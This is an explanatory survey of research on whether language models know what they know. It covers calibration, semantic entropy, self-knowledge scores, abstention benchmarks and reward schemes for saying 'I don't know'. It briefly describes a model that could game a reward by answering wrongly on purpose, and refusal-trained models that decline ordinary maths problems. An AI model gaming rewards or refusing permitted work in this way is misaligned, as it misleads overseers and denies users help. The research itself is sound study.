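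In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found well-calibrated scores on several kinds of multiple-choice question, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Multiple-choice questions are an easy case, though, because they test recognition rather than recall. When researchers ask models to state their confidence in words or numbers, it is mostly too high. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that stated confidence and confidence computed from token probabilities measure different things, so two studies of the same model can easily disagree.

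Agreement among repeated answers needs no judgement from the model at all. The best-known version is semantic entropy, the method in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 paper. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia five times:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "Canberra." | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra, not Sydney." | Canberra |
| "Sydney." | Sydney |
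| "Melbourne." | Melbourne |

A program that compared the wording would find five different answers. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, which gives three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In its simplest form, the entropy is then

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and ln 5, or about 1.61, if they all differed. A high value is a sign that the model has no settled answer. But the entropy would also be 0 if all five answers were "Sydney."

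### Knowing the answer or knowing that the question is easy

A model that gets most questions right can seem to know itself well just by claiming to know everything. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used a measure that corrects for this. They put each trivia question to a model in one conversation and asked in a separate one whether it knew the answer, so that neither reply could influence the other. The measure is

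*d′* = *z*(share of "yes" when right) − *z*(share of "yes" when wrong)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A model whose claims carry no information scores 0. Park and colleagues treat 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect. The two middle columns here follow from their published figures:

| Model | Right answers | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | *d′* |
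|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini's claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results on 90.7% of questions, the highest rate of the three large models. It would have scored 92.7% by saying it knew every answer. Sonnet was more cautious, but when it said it didn't know an answer, it still gave the right one 82% of the time.

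The last row shows the effect of training a small model to judge itself. Park and colleagues made many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, and tested every copy on both kinds of question. A copy earned one point for a right answer and one for a correct claim about whether it knew. They moved the weights towards those of the best-scoring copies and repeated the process. If only the claims had earned points, the model could have learned to answer wrongly on purpose and then correctly say it did not know.

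After training, all five small models had a *d′* between 0.89 and 1.02, up from between 0.04 and 0.64. The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages, and to fictional facts that the researchers had taught a model beforehand, though they never trained it to judge whether it knew those facts.

The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT 5.2, but this doesn't show that it is better at judging what it knows. It got about half the questions wrong, probably including many about subjects that were rare in its training data, and those errors are the easiest to predict. A model that gets 93% right makes few such errors. More of its mistakes may concern subjects it knows well, so they can't be predicted from a lack of familiarity.

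Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate a model's knowledge of itself from a general sense of difficulty. They collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 frontier models on six benchmarks and compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflects what a particular model knows, the more confident of two models should also do better. The relationship between confidence and performance collapsed once they removed the items on which all the models agreed. Mathematics appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models were solving the problems to judge whether they could.

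When a model says that it doesn't know who won a minor chess tournament in 1931, it may be correctly judging that such facts are obscure, without checking whether it has learned the answer. Park and colleagues' result with fictional facts is harder to explain this way, since the model could not have learned from its earlier training which of them were obscure. But that result comes from small models after special training, while Moran and Whiting tested frontier models without further training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe results also leave open the possibility that models have self-knowledge they do not express in their answers.

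### Judgement after learning new facts

Developers often update a model after its main training. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, published in November, asked whether a model's judgement keeps up. They asked the model whether it could answer a question correctly and computed a score from the probabilities of the two replies:

*J* = *P*(yes) / [*P*(yes) + *P*(no)]

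They called a case an illusion when *J* was above 0.5 but the model's answer was wrong, and an omission when *J* was below 0.5 but the answer was right.

To find where in the model the judgement forms, Fu and colleagues corrupted the activations for the subject of the question, restored them one layer at a time and checked when the original judgement came back. In Qwen2.5 7B, restoring the activations had the largest effect at layers 20–21 of 28, about two-thirds of the way through, with six wordings of the question. Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights showed a similar pattern. Earlier work on GPT models had located stored facts about a third of the way through. Fu and colleagues infer that the judgement is separate from recall. The late peak is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any signal that determines the next word has to reach the end of the prompt, and the late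 signal appeared whether or not the model's answer was right.

The main experiment trained seven models on the answers to trivia questions and measured how well *J* then ranked right answers above wrong ones. The last column shows the result when the researchers trained the models on facts and then on judgement:

| Model | Accuracy, before → after facts | AUROC before | AUROC after facts | AUROC after facts and judgement |
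|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but six became worse at judging whether they knew the answer. The 7B model began to report not knowing answers that it would have got right, while the 32B model more often reported knowing answers that it got wrong.

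The table alone is modest evidence. The two smallest models' judgement was close to guessing from the start, and only the 3B model's judgement score fell by more than 0.05. The test questions also differed from the training questions, so the gains in accuracy probably reflect better recall or a better answer format more than the new facts. A separate experiment with the 7B model is more convincing. On questions from its training, its accuracy rose from 68% to 87%, but the AUROC of its judgement fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. On other questions, both accuracy and judgement fell. Semantic entropy did no better there, with an AUROC of 0.526 on the retrained model.

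Fu and colleagues' repair has three stages:

1. They let the model answer in its own words and correct only the wrong part. If it attributes *Pride and Prejudice* to Charlotte Brontë, they replace the name with Jane Austen's and train it on that name alone. This disturbs the rest of the model less than ordinary training does.
2. They save several versions of the model as it learns. They then train a separate set of weights to predict, for each version, whether that version can answer a given question. The judgement therefore has to follow what the model knows at each point.
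3. They reward the model for reasoning briefly, judging whether it can answer, and then either answering correctly or explaining what it doesn't know.

These are the results for the 7B model on questions it had not trained on:

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusions (share of wrong answers) | Omissions (share of right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
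| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The repaired model still claimed to know the answer to 43% of the questions it got wrong. An existing method called EliCal reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model but reduced accuracy to 62%. The new method's main advantage is therefore that it keeps working after an update. When the researchers taught the model three batches of facts without retraining its judgement after the first, illusions rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining its judgement after each batch reduced them to 20%. The method may not suit every model, since training on judgement alone left two Llama 2 models with an AUROC of 0.500.

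### When a wrong answer seems familiar

Koriat found that people's feeling of knowing grows with how much comes to mind, whether it is right or wrong. Fu and colleagues looked for something similar in their trained Qwen model. They took 1,149 questions that it answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, so *J* should have been low for every one. *J* averaged 0.41 when the attempts gave many different answers, but 0.81 when at least four fifths of them gave the same wrong answer. The second group had only 31 questions, and the overall correlation was a modest 0.24. Semantic entropy also misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently, so combining it with *J* would not catch them.

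They also placed short texts before 1,460 questions:

| Text before the question | Average *J* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 39.7% |

False sentences about the subject raised the model's score for whether it could answer more than true ones did, even though the false sentences made it slightly less accurate. Familiarity misled people similarly in Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment. Unrelated words lowered the score sharply without reducing accuracy, so the score evidently depends on the surrounding text as well as on whether the model can answer.

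Fu and colleagues caution that their results do not show a human-like process. They trained the model to predict whether its answers were correct, which is not how people acquire a feeling of knowing. They use the term only to describe what the score does, without implying any experience. They did not run the same tests on the original model, so the sensitivity to context might come from their training.

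Reasoning can make the judgement more accurate. On 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC rose from 0.60 when the model had only the question to 0.91 when it also had its full solution, though judging finished work is closer to a feeling of rightness. However, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made it harder for them to assess themselves.

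Models may fail to detect false statements about people in the cases where checking would be most useful. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) told models to change one detail in a true sentence, for example making the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey Irish, then asked the same model whether the new sentence contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 22% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned step by step. With reasoning, it detected more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Detection was also better for subjects with more Wikipedia page views. The models are old, and they wrote the false sentences on request instead of making the mistakes themselves. But we would expect this pattern if a model can reject a false detail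 only by recalling the true one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know how much they know about a person. They trained small models on the diaries of invented people, with one to eight entries per diary, then asked for all of one person's entries. The smaller models produced a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Models with enough weights and enough training diaries produced the right number. But they may have learned to stop when they could recall no more entries, which wouldn't require knowing the total in advance. The researchers had also trained them on many examples of the task, and no diary was only half learned, whereas facts about a mid-frequency entity often are.

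### Models and people on the same tasks

*Metacognition in LLMs* reports that Cash and colleagues found language models largely overconfident on several tasks. The models, unlike people, also had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had performed. A person who does badly on a quiz usually lowers their estimate of their own score, but a model's estimate tends to stay too high.

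That comparison concerns answers already given, and the results on feeling of knowing are harder to compare. Hart's test covers only questions that people couldn't answer and checks whether they recognise the answers, whereas Fu and colleagues had their model judge every question and checked recall. Including easy questions makes it easier to score well. A fair comparison would ask a model whether it would recognise the answers to questions it got wrong or declined, then test it with four options for each. Since models recognise many facts that they can't recall, they might do reasonably well.

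### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Ordinary accuracy treats "I don't know" and a false answer as equally bad. Declan Jackson and colleagues designed *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to distinguish them. The benchmark covers six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and reports three figures:

- accuracy = right / all questions
- net score = percentage right − percentage wrong
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

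The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model gets right and measures how often it answers the rest wrongly instead of abstaining. It is therefore different from the share of all answers that are false.

The best models scored barely above zero when the benchmark came out in November 2025, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it. Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated less often, while those from OpenAI and xAI ranked high because they knew more. In 2026 Anthropic's position reversed. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

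In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It must therefore be wrong on about 12% of questions, which leaves about 9% that it declines or gets partly right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since its net score is no higher than 64, its accuracy can't be much above 66%. The table adds Fable 5.1's results on the original version of the benchmark:

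| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (original version) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 66% at most | under 5% | 32% at least | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gives more right answers than Gemini but also more wrong ones, so Fable may be better for someone who will check every answer and Gemini for someone who can't. Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1, while the share of questions it declined or got partly right stayed the same. The improvement seems to come from more knowledge, not from declining more often. The two versions of the benchmark contain different questions, but the new one omits the easiest, so the drop in wrong answers probably understates the improvement.

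A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. A model with only 1.7 billion weights has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 8%. The lowest rate on the original version was 1%, from a model with about 1 billion weights.

Anthropic's own tests show the same trade-off. Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of *100Q-Hard*, the company's internal set of difficult questions, correctly and abstained on 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its April 2026 system card. The remaining 27% of answers were wrong. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, so the extra answers were about as likely to be wrong as right.

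How often a model abstains also depends heavily on the prompt. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions that grades each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a note that there was no penalty for a wrong guess. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average, and with the note they declined under 1%. The note could not have changed what the models knew, so the earlier differences between models mostly reflected how willing each was to guess.

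Epoch AI now reports only the share of right answers and has retired the scores from the bare questions. Neither score shows how many of the answers a cautious model withheld would have been right, but comparing the two prompts question by question would. Sonnet 4.5's results on Park and colleagues' trivia questions suggest the number could be large. Both benchmarks sort their questions by subject area, not by how well known each entity is, so their overall scores can't show whether the remaining errors are concentrated on mid-frequency entities.

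## Can these signals make a model abstain on the right questions?

These signals can help. Comparing a model's repeated answers, or training it with penalties for errors, removes many more wrong answers than right ones. But when errors are heavily penalized, four leading models tested in early 2026 still did worse than a model that never answers. Mid-frequency entities are especially difficult because the model has to answer some questions about a familiar name and decline others.

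### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. If nothing in that text distinguishes a person's true birthday from the other 364 dates, a well-calibrated model will give some probability to false dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

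The result is relevant to mid-frequency entities because it concerns facts rather than entities. A composer's name might appear in hundreds of documents but the composer's birthday in only one. The result doesn't cover every hallucination, since models often invent references even though most real papers are mentioned many times.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. A guess has some chance of being right, so on those nine, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.

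*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example in which accuracy alone ranks the model with more wrong answers higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined the rest.

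The researchers then told both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything, getting 21.8% of all questions right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of its original answers. GPT-5-mini had therefore been abstaining mostly on the right questions, and the accuracy ranking penalised it for doing so.

### What a wrong answer should cost

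Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold *t* in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *q*, the expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. An error loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) At a threshold of 0, errors carry no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy.

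Suppose a model recognises a composer's name and can recall 4 of 10 facts about the composer. It would get the other six wrong. With *t* = 0.75, these are the expected results:

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything because the name is familiar | 4 | 6 | −14 |
| Uses a signal that classifies each fact correctly 80% of the time | 3.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Uses a signal that is correct 90% of the time | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
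| Abstains throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a perfect signal | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A signal based only on recognising the name is the same for all ten questions, so the model can only use it to answer all of them or none, and its best possible score is 0. To do better, the model needs a signal about each fact, and that signal has to be correct about 82% of the time just to break even. Ordinary accuracy would give answering everything the same score as using a perfect signal, since both produce four right answers.

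Cheang and colleagues' probes illustrate how demanding this is. Their best AUROC was 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated errors. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a model that used these scores to abstain would earn about 1.8 points in this example at an AUROC of 0.93. It would earn only about 0.03 at 0.69, because avoiding the wrong answers would mean withholding nearly all the right ones too.

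OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. But a model that always abstains is useless, so the difficulty is getting it to abstain on the questions it would get wrong while still giving the four right answers.

### Refusal training and rewards

The simplest way to teach abstention is to find questions the model gets wrong, replace their answers with "I don't know" and train the model on the result. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates several replies to each question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

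Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two approaches. For refusal training they used an existing method called R-Tuning. They asked the model each training question 256 times and changed the answer to "I don't know" if every attempt was wrong. For reinforcement learning they gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and scored abstention as either −1 or 0. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, without access to documents:

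| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Rewards, abstention scored −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Rewards, abstention scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

When abstaining scored the same as an error, the model stopped abstaining altogether. This is direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' claim about incentives, at least when the score is also the training reward.

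Refusal training and the neutral reward led to almost the same number of abstentions, but on very different questions. The model was right on 60% of the questions it answered after training with the neutral reward, compared with 37% after refusal training, which was about the same as before training. Refusal training had made the model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, where refusal training raised the share of answers that were right from 27% to 46% and the neutral reward raised it to 59%.

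The refusal-trained model also abstained unnecessarily. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83.0% right. The model trained with the neutral reward got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%.

One reason may be that the rule for labelling questions as unknown was too strict. If even one of 256 attempts was right, the training data kept the correct answer, so the model learned to answer questions it would almost always get wrong. Many questions about mid-frequency entities could fall into this group. Wei and colleagues also used refusal training only as a comparison for their own method, and another team might have tuned it better.

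With a reward of 0 for abstaining, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, since a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. Raising the reward to 0.5 moves this threshold to 75%. Wei and colleagues tried the higher reward on CRAG, one of the four sets, with documents supplied. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8% and right ones from 56.6% to 50.5%. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one gains 1, the score per 100 questions rises from about −2 to 3, just above the 0 a model would get by always abstaining. The reward for abstaining therefore has to match how much harm errors do in use.

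*KARL* (2026) found that the same fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 could also make a model abstain on everything. When all the replies to a question are either wrong or abstentions, training always favors the abstentions. If this happens on enough questions early in training, every reply becomes an abstention. The replies then all score the same, so the model has nothing further to learn from. Wei and colleagues' models avoided this, perhaps because enough of their questions got at least one right answer, which makes abstention less likely.

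Adjusting the reward as training proceeds might help. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimated the model's confidence on each question from its several replies and weighted the reward for abstaining accordingly. Their method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, though it did not reduce accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

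### Which questions to label "I don't know"

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains why the choice of labels matters so much. During fine-tuning, a model can't learn a useful rule for answering questions about things it knows nothing about. At best, it learns what sort of answer such questions usually have, and it later gives that sort of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

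They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, while the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the trained model chose B or C more often, whatever the right answer was.

The same thing happened with "I don't know". The researchers measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by counting wrong answers among 12 attempts, then trained three models:

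- One learned the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more false answers as questions became less familiar.
- Another learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions. It abstained more as questions became less familiar.
- The last learned "I don't know" equally often, but for questions chosen at random. Its abstentions had nothing to do with familiarity.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but declined to answer them when abstaining scored 0. Under the second scheme, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

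These results come closest to a breakdown by entity frequency, because they show how abstention changes from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones. But Kang and colleagues measured whether the model could answer the question, not how often it had seen the entity, so a question about an obscure fact about Marilyn Monroe would count as unfamiliar. For this reason, labelling by question is better than labelling by name. But it can work only if the activations distinguish facts the model can recall from facts it can't, and Cheang and colleagues' refusal training produced refusals for only 33% of associated errors, compared with 82% of unassociated ones.

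### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning Wei and colleagues' Llama model on correct answers raised its share of wrong answers from 53% to 75% and lowered its share of right ones. Some of the training answers were probably facts the model had never learned.

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues had pointed out this danger in 2024, when they found that models hallucinated more as the share of new facts in their fine-tuning data increased. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the study, hallucination may fall at first and rise only with further training.

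Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied the problem with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. In some versions, they replaced all the fine-tuning questions on one attribute, such as university, with questions about the 1,000 people left out of the initial training.

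After this change, the model's accuracy on the same attribute fell by more than half, even though it had already learned the tested facts. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real questions from Wikidata. It fell most when all the training examples for an attribute were new to the model. Even a few new facts seriously reduced accuracy if no known facts of the same kind accompanied them.

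The model also attended less to the person's name when answering. Ferrando and colleagues found that some attention heads attend less to unknown entities than to known ones, so training on new facts may make a model treat known people more like unknown ones. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in attention during training, accuracy on the affected attribute fell much less, which suggests that the change in attention causes some of the errors.

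The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. When the training questions contained new facts, accuracy fell by 16.6% on test questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on those with the same meaning but different wording. Teaching new facts in one common question format could therefore lower accuracy on many unrelated questions in that format.

Dang and colleagues' remedy was to put some known facts at the end of the training data. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and even 5% helped. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well. The main findings also held in models of up to 32 billion weights. However, the models had to answer every question, so the study does not show whether the remedy restores abstention. Fu and colleagues' work suggests that a model's judgement of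 what it knows would need updating too.

### Checking an answer before giving it

Researchers can also leave the model's weights alone and withhold answers that fail a check. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The figures below follow from the published scores, and the last column applies a cost of 3 points per error to 100 questions:

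| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | −13 → 34 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | −83 → 0 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | −92 → −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | −53 → −26 |

The check removed between two and four wrong answers for every right answer it withheld, but only Gemini clearly beat a policy of never answering. The remaining wrong answers were mostly ones the model gave twice, and errors based on strong associations are especially likely to be repeated.

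A probe could trigger a refusal with less computation, because it needs only one answer. In the earlier example, Obeso and colleagues' probe checks a long answer with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones. If each error loses 3 points, withholding everything the probe flags (about 14 invented entities and 8 real ones) would raise the score from 20 to about 55. But if only 40 of 100 details were correct, as in the example of the composer, the score would rise from −140 to about −14, still worse than saying nothing. A stricter threshold could bring it above zero, but only by withholding more of the correct details.

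The same probe can therefore be useful for subjects a model has learned well but inadequate for those it has learned only partly. This calculation assumes the probe works equally well on both, which is optimistic because probes tend to do worse on errors built on real associations.

Changing the activations directly has a similar problem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered Llama, Gemma and Qwen models towards abstention and compared the effect on their confident and uncertain errors. Abstention always rose more on the uncertain errors. It hardly changed on the confident ones until the steering was strong enough to suppress correct answers too. At one strength, Llama's abstention rate rose by 40 percentage points on confident errors and 33 points on correct answers.

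A weak signal may be more useful for triggering a search than for triggering a refusal. If a probe wrongly flags a correct answer, a refusal loses that answer, while a search only takes extra time and computation. Another option is to let the model reason first, since reasoning recovers many stored facts that models fail to recall directly.

Models that can search still need to abstain. Wei and colleagues also supplied their models with documents for every question. Without further training, Llama's right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it abstained less. Training with the neutral reward cut wrong answers to 18.8% and raised right answers to 44.4%. The documents helped most when the model had also learned to abstain if they did not settle the question.

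### Adjusting to the cost of errors

Even with a good signal, a model needs to adjust its threshold for abstaining to the penalty for errors. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points.

Poor signals probably explain only part of why models fail to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for errors in tests that included GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same and ranked their answers equally well, but they failed to abstain even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. A simple program could have used the same confidence scores to withhold the riskiest answers.

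Models use something like confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) calculated GPT-4o's confidence from its output probabilities. That confidence score predicted its abstentions better than any other measure tested. With no threshold in the prompt, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 77%. That would be a sensible threshold if wrong answers lost about 3 points, but too high if they lost none and too low if they lost 9.

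Earlier attempts to train one model to follow different thresholds failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a mathematical reason. A common training method scores each reply by subtracting the average reward for its group of replies and dividing by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

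If half the replies to a question are right and half are wrong, the right ones get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. The size affects the advantages only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The penalties at high thresholds were then large enough to dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds. This scaling does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it multiplies every reward at a given threshold by the same positive number.

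They trained Qwen3 4B this way and tested it on eight sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. When they raised the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. Raising the threshold had little effect on models trained with the older methods.

This method does give control over abstention, but the control is imprecise and withholds many right answers. At the highest threshold, the model should have been right at least 90% of the time it answered, but it was right 81% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 9 for an error, it would lose an average of 0.9 points per answer. Raising the threshold also made the model withhold roughly 14 right answers and 16 wrong ones per 100 questions. The averages include mathematics problems, where a model can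 often check its work, so they may overstate how well the method would do on facts about people and places.

The largest models have improved since Kalai and colleagues' tests. If each error lost 3 points, Claude Fable 5.2's results on the current version of AA-Omniscience would give it about 43 points per 100 questions, well above the zero a model would get by never answering. If each error lost 9 points, it would score about −29. Gemini 4 Carbon, which gives far fewer wrong answers, would probably score above zero with either penalty. Neither model was told about these penalties, and the benchmark's questions differ from SimpleQA's, so the figures don't show whether either model would adjust if the penalty changed.
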